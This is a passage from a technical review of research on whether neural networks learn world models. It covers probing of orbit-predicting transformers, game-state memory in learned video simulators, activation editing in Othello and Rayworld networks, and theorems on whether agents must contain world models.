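The first change is to use fewer bins for the coordinates or to enter them as ordinary numbers. The original transformer used 7,000 separate bins and began training with no information about which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe on the numbers it had learned for each bin could recover the bin's position with an R² of only about 0.86. The force depends on distance, so a poor map of positions should make it harder to compute. Using fewer bins improves the map, and entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers makes it unnecessary to learn one.

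With ordinary numbers, small errors accumulate when the transformer predicts a long path from its own output, and the generated planet may fall into the star or fly away. The second change adds random noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformer learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted paths more accurately than versions that used bins.

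These two changes produced what Liu and colleagues call a Keplerian model. When the transformer received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9.

Liu and colleagues' third change was to restrict the transformer to the last two positions, which are too few to fit an ellipse directly. This produced the Newtonian representation, with the R² for the force rising to about 0.999 and that for the ellipse falling to about 0.9. The transformer with the longer input had lower errors over long paths, so accuracy alone did not favour the force.

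The probe's success with two positions is less surprising than it may seem. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration.

Rearranging this gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of the three positions:

acceleration = (next position − 2 × current position + previous position)/Δt².

The transformer receives two of these positions and outputs the third. If its activations contain all three, a linear probe can approximately recover the components of the force from them, because force is proportional to acceleration when the planet's mass is fixed. The approximation is worse close to the star, but any accurate network of this kind would still probably score highly. The force may therefore fail the "emergent" condition for a world model, because it is a simple function of the inputs and the output.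 Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so they did not show that the transformer uses the force to make its prediction.

Restricting the transformer to two positions also works only because the star's mass never changes. From two positions, it can infer where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, but not how strongly the star pulls on it. In the solar systems that Vafa and colleagues simulated, the star's mass varied tenfold, so the transformer would need at least a third position to infer the pull.

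A network that learns a Keplerian model can still represent the state of the system. If the star's mass is known, the ellipse, the direction of travel and the planet's place on the ellipse determine the planet's velocity. But the network may lack a rule that applies to other systems, such as three bodies that pull on one another.

### Did fine-tuning destroy the evidence?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object to this test because fine-tuning changes the network, so a poor result may reflect damage rather than what the network had learned before. Their alternative, PhyIP, keeps the network frozen, fits a linear probe to its activations and then uses symbolic regression to describe the probe's outputs.

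They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of predicting the force in 50 test sets outside the original training range.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Small nonlinear probe on the frozen transformer | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
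| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The frozen transformer therefore contained much more readable information about the force than the fully fine-tuned version revealed. Fine-tuning barely changed the early layers but greatly changed the activations in the deeper ones. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with speed and with distance from the star each fell by about 0.15, while information about mass remained.

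This loss more plausibly comes from overfitting to the small number of labelled points than from the narrow fine-tuning data, which Internò and colleagues blame. Every star in that data had the mass of the sun, and they suggest that the transformer discarded speed and distance because the task no longer required them. But when the masses are fixed, distance determines how the force varies along an orbit. Narrow data also cannot explain the strange formulas that Vafa and colleagues found, because those came from fine-tuning on thousands of systems with different stars.

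Results from simulated fluids suggest that fine-tuning does not always cause this much damage. In a simulation of turbulent gas, a linear probe on a frozen network predicted the total internal energy with a correlation of 0.83, and full fine-tuning reached 0.81. In a simulated supernova, the original network predicted the explosion poorly and the linear probe's correlation was only about 0.2, but fine-tuning reached 0.71. The network had apparently learned the new task during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore make a network's earlier knowledge look either better or worse than it was.

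The evidence that the frozen transformer contained Newton's law is much weaker than the evidence that it contained information about the force. The probe's correlation of 0.91 leaves about 17% of the variation unexplained. The probe did considerably worse on two planets in our solar system, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus and an average error of about 70% for Uranus.

The three formulas that Internò and colleagues list for the frozen transformer are also unconvincing. The simplest is F ≈ 1/(1/r + 1.16), which makes gravity grow stronger with distance, from 0.46 at r = 1 to 0.79 at r = 10. The second consists of nested sine functions. Only the best one contains an inverse-square term, 0.1/r², added to a sine expression. The researchers treat this expression as noise, but they already knew which term to look for.

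### Absent, damaged or unused

The results for the frozen transformer make it unlikely that information about the force was entirely absent. Liu and colleagues also found much of this information (R² of about 0.9) in their own transformer with a long input. It is still disputed whether this information amounts to a law that the network uses or is a by-product of representing positions and velocities.

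A high correlation is not enough to establish that a model has learned a physical law, as Bao (2026) shows in *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*. Bao studied DreamerV3, a learned simulator, after training it on videos of a frictionless pendulum, whose energy stays constant as it swings. Bao searched the activations for a quantity that also stayed constant, without giving the search any information about energy. In three trained networks, this quantity correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. In six untrained networks, the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.908. It can be high without training because an untrained network's activations can also preserve the pendulum's position and speed.

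Bao's search allowed more complicated formulas than a linear probe does, so these figures are not directly comparable with the orbit transformer's 0.91. But Internò and colleagues did not compare the orbit transformer with an untrained one, so some of that 0.91 may not come from training.

Bao also tested whether the learned quantity mattered for prediction. It stayed nearly constant while the simulator received real frames, then drifted when the simulator had to continue without them. Pushing it back towards its starting value at each step reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9 to 3.5%. Random corrections of the same kind usually made the predictions much worse, though in one of the three networks a few worked better than the energy correction. The gain is small, but it suggests that a network may represent a physical constraint and still make predictions that violate it.

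The studies of orbits lack a comparable test. Researchers could change the frozen transformer's activations along the direction that the force probe reads and check whether the planet's next position shifts by the amount Newton's law requires. A match for stars and distances outside the training range would be good evidence that the law was present and that fine-tuning had hidden it. If the path did not change, the dispute would remain unresolved, because the edit might have missed another copy of the information.

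## Playable video worlds: whether the game's state is kept

In DreamerV3, the quantity that tracked the pendulum's energy drifted once the simulator had to continue without real frames. Playable simulators nearly always run without real frames, because they build each new frame on ones they generated earlier. They can lose any part of the game's state that those earlier frames don't preserve.

### From a key press to the next frame

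A conventional game engine doesn't compute the next picture from the last one. It stores the state of the game, s, such as the position and health of every character. When the player takes an action a, the engine applies the rules to get a new state and then draws it:

s(next) = f(s, a), picture = draw(s(next)).

*From Pixels to States*, a survey of learned simulators by Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), uses an example from *Black Myth: Wukong*. When the player presses the attack key, the engine checks the character's stamina and whether the boss is open to attack, then determines whether the blow lands before drawing the result.

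Most learned simulators have no separate record of the state. They draw the next picture from a probability distribution that depends on the last k pictures and actions:

next picture ~ p(picture | last k pictures, last k actions).

GameNGen, which simulates DOOM, takes the last 64 frames as input (k = 64), covering 3.2 seconds at 20 frames per second. Each new frame replaces the oldest one in the input.

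GameNGen imitates one game, whereas Google DeepMind's Genie systems generate many different worlds. The first Genie learned a set of possible actions from internet videos with no record of key presses. Genie 3, from 2025, produces explorable three-dimensional scenes at 24 frames per second, according to *Matrix-Game 4.0* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a report on a competing system.

Google DeepMind introduced Genie 4 in October 2026. It adds sound and lets users change the world with written instructions as they play. Sessions last about two minutes, up from one, according to *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (gen-ai.news, 2026). *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Gemini language models run in the background to keep the world consistent, but that longer sessions still have visible errors.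 Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026).

### Ball, paddles and score in two Atari simulators

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two learned simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In Pong, the player and a computer opponent hit a ball back and forth. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and uses a ten-layer transformer to predict the next frame's symbols. DIAMOND is a diffusion model.

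Zhang read the true positions and scores from each game's memory, then fitted probes on 10,000 frames per game. The table shows the R² for Breakout at the best layer.

| Quantity | Raw pixels, linear | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
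| Player's paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Linear probes scored within 0.06 of nonlinear ones in IRIS and within 0.10 in DIAMOND. In Pong, which has a simpler screen, linear probes predicted the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND, and nonlinear probes reached about 0.99 in both.

The paddle and score results don't show what the simulators learned, because a linear probe can read both almost perfectly from the raw pixels. The ball results are better evidence, but their pixel baseline is doubtful, because a score as low as −1.31 means that the probe overfitted, not that the pixels lack the ball's position. In IRIS, a probe on the component that compresses single frames recovers the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.83, which rises only to 0.85 with the transformer that predicts the game.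 Most of the information the probe recovers therefore comes from encoding the current frame rather than from learning how the game works.

Zhang tested whether IRIS uses these quantities by pushing one layer's activations along each probe's direction while the model simulated Breakout. Stronger pushes changed the predicted symbols more, with a correlation of about 0.97. But almost any push should have a larger effect as it grows, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions and no check that the ball or paddle moved to the intended place. The effects were also small. The strongest reported push along a ball direction changed the predictions by a divergence of 0.002, which means at most about 3% of the probability moved between symbols. For the paddle, the divergence was 0.033, or at most about 13%. These results are much weaker evidence that IRIS uses the quantities than the edits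 to Othello boards were for the Othello model.

Zhang probed only the height of the opponent's paddle in Pong, which leaves open whether either simulator represents the opponent's policy, the rule it uses to choose its moves. A simulator has to predict where the paddle will move to predict the next frame, but "follow the ball" might be enough for that. A better test would be to train a simulator on opponents with different habits and check whether its activations distinguish them when the screen looks the same. Karvonen did something similar in chess by probing for the players' skill.

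### Health bars and rooms out of view

DOOM shows the player's health and ammunition at the bottom of the screen, so GameNGen can copy these numbers from one frame to the next, however short its memory is. But once a door that the player opened has been out of view for 3.2 seconds, none of the 64 frames in GameNGen's input shows it. Two games that differ only in whether the door is open would then give GameNGen the same input, so it would have to make the same predictions for both. Its activations cannot represent the door's state either, unless something in those frames indicates it.

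Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, made this weakness easy to see. When the player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the player's surroundings and generated a new place (Willison, 2024).

Designers have since added longer memories, which *From Pixels to States* divides into two types. Most systems store past pictures and retrieve the relevant ones, such as those taken from a similar position. This works for a room that never changes, but if an explosion destroys a building and the player looks away, the system may retrieve an old picture and show the building intact when the player looks back. The newer type updates an estimate of the parts of the world that are out of view, which is closer to what a game engine does.

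*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested what video networks retain about a hidden object. Xie and Alanwar made pairs of videos. In each pair, a moving ball continued behind a hidden strip in one video and vanished in the other. V-JEPA 2's predictor received only the visible part and predicted the activations for the strip. They then checked whether this prediction was closer to the encoder's activations for the video with the ball or for the one without it.

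At the moment the ball disappeared, the prediction from one version of V-JEPA 2 was closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes, but about 0.27 seconds later this had fallen to 0%. A faint trace of the ball remained in the predictions, but it was too weak to change the result. When the researchers also hid a random 90% of the surrounding picture, as in the model's original training, the same version kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds.

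The same design can avoid this failure after more training. Xie and Alanwar trained the predictor for another 3,000 steps on synthetic videos of balls in boxes. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball would be there when the box opened rose from 5% to 100%, and it still predicted that boxes that had never held a ball would be empty. They describe this as a learned prior about containers, which is narrower than a general memory for hidden things. Cosmos, a generator that predicts video piece by piece, kept a stationary hidden object for over two seconds but lost one carried inside a moving box.

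Larger benchmarks also test what happens out of view, but several rely on a vision-language model to judge whether an object's return looks natural. *World Observer* (2026) points out that such a judge cannot verify where the object should have moved while it was out of view. A simulator could lose a car's position, redraw the car in a believable place and still pass.

### Predicting the game's variables

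If a simulator loses track of important variables, designers can train it to predict them explicitly. In *StatePlay*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a Street Fighter game. Five variables matter: the timer, each fighter's health, and each fighter's skill meter, which must be full before the fighter can use a special attack. The researchers recorded these values from the game's memory alongside 10,000 five-second clips.

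StatePlay adds a small branch for the variables to Wan 2.2, a video generator. The branch receives the variables' true values for the first frame and predicts their values in later frames. It exchanges information with the generator at every layer, so the predicted health and the picture can influence each other. To measure the benefit, Lin and colleagues generated 100 clips and had two language models judge whether each showed the right outcome, such as the correct winner. They also trained an existing simulator, ReactiveGWM, on the same clips without the variables.

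| System | Accuracy of predicted variables (1 is perfect) | Right outcome, judged by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Right outcome, judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReactiveGWM | – | 63.7% | 59.7% |
| StatePlay with one shared network | 0.943 | 64.7% | 67.7% |
| StatePlay with two branches | 0.947 | 82.3% | 78.3% |

The full system beat ReactiveGWM by 18.6 percentage points with either judge. Both systems started from the same video generator, so the comparison is fairly well controlled, but it covers only one game.

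The version with one shared network predicted the variables almost as accurately as the full system, but its clips followed the rules much less often. A network can evidently output the right health value and still draw the wrong ending. Probing experiments face the same problem, because a network may not use a quantity that a probe can read from it.

A short memory cannot explain most of ReactiveGWM's errors, because the game displays the health bars, meters and timer on screen. In one example, a fighter with no health left kept standing and attacking. ReactiveGWM may have failed to represent the health bar accurately, or failed to connect it to the outcome of the fight. Lin and colleagues did not probe its activations, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

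### Moving the state into a separate program

Three designs from October 2026 keep the game's state outside the video generator. In Matrix-Game 4.0, ordinary game code keeps track of health, inventory and collisions. For every frame, it draws a rough version of the scene from plain blocks and describes the visible objects in a caption. A video generator turns these into a detailed picture. The game code also keeps the state of everything out of view, so the generator doesn't have to store it. The system runs at 60 frames per second on one consumer graphics card, with a delay of 112 milliseconds between a key press and its visible effect. The published evaluation measures speed and shows example clips, but does not measure how often the pictures match the state kept by the game code.

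Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of agreement in *State World Models*. For example, when a player tries to open a locked chest, the first frame looks the same whether or not the player holds a key, but the chest should open only if the player has one. The researchers built 50 such pairs of cases and counted a pair as correct only if both videos ended as the rules required.

The system runs the rules in code, writes an instruction describing the outcome, and sends it to an unmodified video generator, MiniMax-H3. After each turn, a vision-language model examines the video and suggests updates to the stored state. The program rejects any that contradict the rules, so if the video wrongly shows a locked chest opening, the chest stays locked in the stored state.

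| What MiniMax-H3 received | Pairs with both endings right |
|---|---|
| The hidden value and the rule that applies | 32% |
| The same, with the required ending spelled out | 64% |
| The instruction written by the full system | 92% |

A generator that did not use the hidden value would get both videos right at most 25% of the time, because if it showed one ending with probability p, it would show the other with probability at most 1 − p, and p(1 − p) is never more than 25%. MiniMax-H3 got both right 32% of the time, which is only slightly better. It got 66% of individual videos right, compared with at most 50% for such a generator, so the value had some influence.

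The prompt supplied the hidden value every time, so this test measures whether a generator can turn a stated rule into the right event, not memory. The rise from 64% to 92% probably comes from clearer instructions. Running the rules in code cannot explain it, because the generator already had the required ending when it scored 64%.

*ONEIRA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested persistence more directly. A coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, keeps a table that lists each object in the scene, its position and whether an action has changed it. A simple engine draws the table as coloured boxes, and a version of MiniMax-H3 trained on such drawings produces the video. When Oneira retrieves old frames for reference, it leaves out any that conflict with the table, which avoids the problem of the restored building.

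In each of 50 test cases, an action changed an object, and the camera then turned away and came back. The object kept its changed state in 80% of cases with Oneira and 68% with ordinary MiniMax-H3, which was given the same number of old frames but no table. Three other interactive generators scored between 39% and 44%. Oneira's lead over MiniMax-H3 is about six cases, which could be partly chance, and Oneira had also received extra training for this kind of task.

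The lower scores are hard to interpret. In a separate set of cases, YUME 1.5, one of the three other generators, carried out the requested action only 5% of the time but scored 41% for keeping the changed state. The judge may therefore have given credit for something other than a requested change that lasted.

### What the separate programs reveal about video generators

The evidence from these designs fits a limited memory for things out of view better than it fits the absence of a world model. For a simulator like GameNGen, that limit follows from its input, and MiniMax-H3's score with old frames suggests that supplying more of the past can preserve many changes. The StatePlay results show a further weakness: the simulator broke the rules even when the variables were visible. Even so, it may have represented the values but failed to connect them to their consequences.

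Designers would also have good reasons to keep state in code even if a generator could track it perfectly. Code applies a rule the same way every time, and several players can share one state. A Matrix-Game player can ask for a shield that breaks after a set amount of damage, and the coding agent adds the rule without retraining the generator. A generator that had learned the rules of one game from video would be harder to change this way.

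None of the three projects reports probing its video generator for the state that the program supplies. Other generators represent some of the relevant quantities. For example, Kneifl and colleagues showed that Wan 2.1 represents the speed of visible balls. Supplying the state may make it less necessary for a generator to represent that state, but it does not show that the generator was unable to do so.

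### Does the understanding come from the text encoder?

*Matrix-Game 4.0* argues that much of the apparent understanding in video generators comes from the text encoder, which converts a written prompt into numbers, or from a language model that prepares the prompt. The diffusion network acts more like a renderer, according to the report. It supports this view with an analogy to translation, from language into pictures, rather than with an experiment.

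The *State World Models* results fit the second half of the claim. MiniMax-H3 did twice as well when the prompt spelled out the ending, as expected of a network that draws events better than it works them out. But the results do not show that the text encoder supplies the missing reasoning. The shorter prompt already contained the hidden value and the rule, and the encoder did not make up for the missing ending. The person or program that wrote the longer prompt had already worked out that ending.

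Lin and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the choice of encoder matters less than other parts of the design. StatePlay and ReactiveGWM use the same text encoder, so it cannot account for the 18.6-point difference between them. Another simulator, HY-World 1.5, uses a language model that handles both text and images as its encoder. After training on the same fighting clips, it showed the right outcome only about 40% of the time, the lowest score of any system trained on those clips. HY-World 1.5 differs from the others in many ways, so its low score is weak evidence.

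Networks that never receive text can also learn a lot about what they depict. StyleGAN represents depth without captions, and IRIS and DIAMOND simulate moving balls without a text encoder. Kneifl and colleagues also read gravity from Wan 2.1's activations with an empty prompt, although Wan was trained on captioned videos.

Most of this counter-evidence concerns shape and motion, but the claim is mainly about meaning, such as the fact that a key opens a chest. A diffusion network could represent how a ball moves and still need text to represent what objects are for. Researchers could test this by giving a generator the same opening frames with informative, empty and misleading prompts, then scoring motion separately from outcomes that depend on an object's purpose. If the claim is right, empty prompts should worsen those outcomes much more than the motion.

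## Othello with changed rules and Rayworld: when a model's state can be set

Systems such as Matrix-Game 4.0 keep a game's state outside the video generator. A more direct method would be to write the state into the generator's activations, as researchers did when they flipped discs in Othello networks' internal representation of the board. To study when this works, Brodjian and colleagues trained networks of the same design in the same way and changed only the world that produced the data. Each network was a transformer with eight layers and about 25 million weights, trained on 18 million sequences.

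### Four versions of Othello

The researchers changed two rules of Othello, one about where a player may place a disc and one about whether trapped discs turn over.

| Version | Where a new disc may go | Discs that turn over per move |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it traps a line of opposing discs | 2.2 |
| Adjacent, with flips | Next to any disc of the player's own colour | 0.27 |
| Adjacent, no flips | Next to any disc of the player's own colour | 0 |
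| Standard, no flips | Where it traps a line of opposing discs | 0 |

For each edit, the researchers took the first 20 moves of a game, changed the colour of one disc in the network's representation of the board, and compared the network's next prediction with the legal moves on the altered board. They skipped edits that left the legal moves unchanged.

### Rayworld

Rayworld is a flat world in which two discs move in straight lines at constant speed and never touch. An observer sees them as a single line of 128 pixels. Each pixel corresponds to a ray from the observer and shows the brightness of the nearest disc on that ray, or 0 if there is none. One disc has a brightness of 0.4 and the other 0.8. A disc covers more pixels when it is nearer and may hide the other disc, but the pixels do not give distances directly.

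The state consists of eight numbers, two for the position and two for the velocity of each of the two discs. The network receives only the lines of pixels and predicts the next line. An edit moves one disc to a random free position without changing its velocity.

In other versions, the observer casts only 16, 8 or 5 rays at larger discs, or the discs sometimes vanish for up to 12 frames.

### Steering and the inverse map

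The researchers edited each network in two ways. The first was steering along a probe. With a linear probe, they made the smallest sufficient change at one layer. With a nonlinear probe, they took 100 small steps at a starting layer and did the same at every later layer.

The second was an inverse map, a small network g trained on pairs of simulator states and activations. It takes a desired state s* and returns a complete set of activations:

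h* = g(s*).

The researchers replace all 512 activations for the latest move or frame at one layer with h*, and the later layers compute a prediction from the new values. Because the inverse map doesn't rely on a probe, it can work even when the probe has found a direction that the network ignores. Neither method learns from examples of what the edited output should be.

To score an edit, the researchers look only at the pixels or squares that it should change. Let d(old) be the distance from the network's prediction to the correct output without the edit, and d(new) the distance to the correct output with it. Then

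edit index = (d(old) − d(new)) / (d(old) + d(new)).

An index of +1 means the prediction matches the edited world exactly, and −1 means it still matches the original. If the prediction is 0.3 from the original world's output and 0.1 from the edited world's, the index is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = +0.5.

An edit could score well on those pixels but ruin the rest of the picture, so the researchers also measure fidelity, the share of the whole output's error that the edit removes. They count a method as successful if its average index is at least +0.4 and its fidelity is at least 0.25.

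### Which edits worked

Each linear probe score below is the fraction of the error from uninformed guessing that the probe removes, so 1 is perfect. The last three columns give the edit index.

| World | Probe on raw input | Probe on network | Linear steering | Nonlinear steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent, with flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
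| Othello, adjacent, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.305 | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.329 | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.277 | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

All three methods work on standard Othello. None works on either of the two versions without flips, although a linear probe recovers the board perfectly or almost perfectly from the network's activations. The probe does just as well on the raw list of moves, so the board fails the "learned" condition that Li and colleagues set for a world model. Poor prediction doesn't explain the failures, because every network closed at least 99% of the gap between a trivial guess and the best possible prediction.

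In Rayworld, only the inverse map can set the discs' positions. This is clearest in a version where each disc fades smoothly towards its edges. A linear probe scored 0.962 on the trained network, 0.615 on an untrained one and 0.152 on the raw pixels, so training had made the state much easier to read. But linear steering scored −0.09.

Steering improved when the researchers described positions by category instead of by coordinates. In the network with 8 rays, nonlinear steering rose from −0.07 to between +0.35 and +0.39 when the categories were cells of an ordinary grid. It reached +0.59 when each category contained all the positions that look the same to the observer. This suggests that the network records how the discs look rather than where they are.

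The failure on the adjacent version without flips is less complete than the table suggests. An inverse map fitted only to activations after move 20 scored +0.86 on edits at that move. It also worked a few moves earlier or later, but only when the same player was about to move. The activations can therefore represent the altered board, but a single map for the whole game did not produce the right ones.

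### What the layers show

In standard Othello, the inverse map succeeds only after the fourth and fifth layers. The network seems to assemble the board by then and compute the legal moves from it. To test this, the researchers stopped later layers from attending to earlier moves. Blocking this attention in the last two layers raised the prediction loss by only 0.013, from about 2.03. Blocking it in every layer from the fifth onward raised the loss by at least 0.258.

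The Rayworld network has no such stage. When the researchers sent the activations from each layer straight to the output, a rough version of the next frame appeared after the third layer and most of the final picture after the fifth. The inverse map improved over the same layers, so the map probably works by supplying a partly drawn frame.

The inverse map may draw much of the next frame itself. Another small network of the same size, trained to draw the next frame directly from the simulator's state, scored +0.61 without the transformer, about the same as the inverse map's +0.59. A successful inverse map is therefore useful for controlling a generator, but it is weak evidence that the generator represents the state.

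Averaging the activations from the ten most similar training states scored only +0.33 in Rayworld and failed in every version of Othello, so the map does more than retrieve similar examples.

### Causal states

Brodjian and colleagues explain their results with an idea from Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*. Two histories, h and h′, belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

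P(future | h) = P(future | h′).

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states are the smallest summary of the past that still allows the best possible prediction. Training a network to predict does not reward it for keeping distinctions beyond those between causal states. The simulator's state is always detailed enough for prediction, but it may contain distinctions that never affect the data the network receives.

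The version of Othello that keeps the trapping rule but has no flips is the clearest example. The four starting discs form a small checkerboard, with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4 (rows numbered from the bottom). Colours alternate along each row and column, so a new disc can trap only one opposing disc in either direction, and it lands two squares from a disc of its own colour. Those two squares have the same colour on a checkerboard, so the new disc fits the pattern. All the discs on a diagonal match, so no player can trap anything diagonally. Every game therefore extends the same checkerboard, and a disc's square determines its colour.

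To predict legal moves in this game, a network needs to record only which squares are occupied and whose turn it is, not the colours of the discs. A player may move to an empty square if it has that player's checkerboard colour and the next two squares in some direction along its row or column are occupied.

Suppose Black opens with C5. The disc on D5 stays white, and White can play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5. An experimenter then changes D5 to black in the network's internal state. Under the trapping rule, White's legal moves should become C4, C6 and E6. But the occupied squares have not changed, so a network that uses the simpler rule will keep predicting the original five moves. It has no separate record of colour to change, and no training game shows how a black disc on D5 would affect the legal moves.

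The explanation works less well for the adjacent version without flips, where colour does affect the legal moves. The researchers kept only edits that changed those moves, so the causal state must include the colours they tried to change. Steering failed even when they changed two discs at once to produce a board that a real game could reach, although the inverse map scored +0.88 in that case.

A better explanation for this version may be how easily the network can work out a disc's colour. Without flips, the colour depends only on who placed the disc, so any layer can look it up in the list of moves. With flips, it depends on a long series of captures, so it helps to compute the board once and store the result. Consistent with this, the inverse map's score on single-disc edits rose to +0.40 when the researchers also changed the activations at the move that had placed the disc. Causal states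 describe what information a predictor needs, but not where or in what form a network stores it.

Brodjian and colleagues suggest that the Rayworld network also avoids computing the state, by shifting and refining recent frames. A simpler system shows how this could work. Imagine a point that moves around a circle by a fixed angle θ at each step, where an observer sees only its horizontal position y. One reading is not enough to predict the next, because the point could be on the upper or lower half of the circle. Two readings are enough:

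y(next) = 2 cos θ × y(now) − y(previous).

A network could use this formula without calculating the point's height. *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) proves that the latest reading alone cannot predict the next one in this system, but the last two readings determine the full state. The Rayworld network may use recent frames in the same way.

The researchers also suggest that the causal state in Rayworld is coarser than the simulator's state, but one version of Rayworld casts doubt on this. In it, five observers around the edge see the discs at once, and a nonlinear probe can read the state from the raw frames with a score of 0.981. Histories with noticeably different positions should then lead to different futures, so the causal state should be nearly as detailed as the simulator's, yet steering still failed.

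### Viewpoints that the network cannot predict

The causal-state account implies that a network will be easier to edit if it must prepare for many possible questions about the future, because it then needs a more detailed summary of the past. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by drawing each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint. The network was given the next viewpoint only after it had read the current frame. In one design, it had to predict the next frame using only the activations it had computed before it was given that viewpoint. In another, it could also look back at all the earlier frames.

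| Rays | Training | Linear steering | Nonlinear steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | One fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 | Changing viewpoint, stored activations only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 | Changing viewpoint, full history available | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 | One fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 | Changing viewpoint, stored activations only | +0.20 | +0.14 |

With 8 rays, both kinds of steering became successful by the researchers' standard. With 128 rays, both improved but still fell short of that standard. The network with access to the full history did badly, as the researchers had predicted, because it could put off using the old frames until it received the viewpoint.

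The successful design differs from the original in having both changing viewpoints and a restriction on looking back. The third row shows that changing viewpoints alone are not enough. The researchers do not report a network with the restriction and a fixed viewpoint, so the restriction alone might account for some or all of the gain.

All these networks are small transformers of one design, and the edits concern only the next prediction. In standard Rayworld, an edit with the inverse map scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after. The transformer processes its whole history again at every step, and all but one of those frames still show the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also rewrote the earlier frames by running the altered world backwards. That is easy for discs that move in straight lines, but it would be much harder for a game in which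 explosions destroy buildings. So a program that keeps a game's state in code would have to do more than write that state into a transformer once.

### Do capable systems need a world model?

Some researchers have tried to prove that any sufficiently capable system must contain a world model. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that this theorem allows a "model" that responds to every situation in the same way.

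Richens and colleagues proved a more informative theorem about agents that pursue goals. They define a world model as a good estimate of how actions change the state, whereas the definition used for Othello concerns only what the state is now. Their theorem assumes that:

- the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and its rules never change;
- every state can be reached from every other;
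- the agent sees the full state and chooses its actions without randomness;
- the agent can pursue goals with up to n steps, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof shows how to recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with unknown probability p. The agent can choose the goal of moving left and then having the door open at most k times in ten presses, or the goal of moving right and then having it open more than k times. A perfect agent picks the more likely outcome. If p is 0.3, the chance of at most two openings is 38% and of at most three is 65%, so the agent goes right for k = 2 and left for k = 3. Someone who sees only these two choices can work out that p lies between about 0.26 and 0.36.

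Longer goals give more precise estimates. For a transition with probability P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.3, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07. The theorem gives no useful limit for single-step goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action, even if its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

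In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals. This is reassuring, because few real agents would meet the theorem's conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects that general agents do not perform equally well on all tasks, and replaces the overall guarantee with separate guarantees for individual transitions.

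The theorem does not cover passive generators such as Othello networks and video generators, because they do not receive goals and choose actions to achieve them. Othello also breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, because discs never leave the board. The theorem assumes that the full state is visible, which is rarely true of video. Even where the theorem applies, it does not establish a world model in the sense used for Othello. It recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices alone, so it would apply equally to an agent that looked up every choice in an enormous table.

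*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. But the goals must still refer to the true state. If they refer only to what the agent observes, a perfect agent may have no model of the world behind its observations. Training a video generator is closer to this case, because the targets are pictures.

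In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must work out from experience which of several environments it is in. They prove that the agent's memory must distinguish two environments if the same situation requires different actions in each. The theorem does not require the memory to distinguish environments in which the same actions work.

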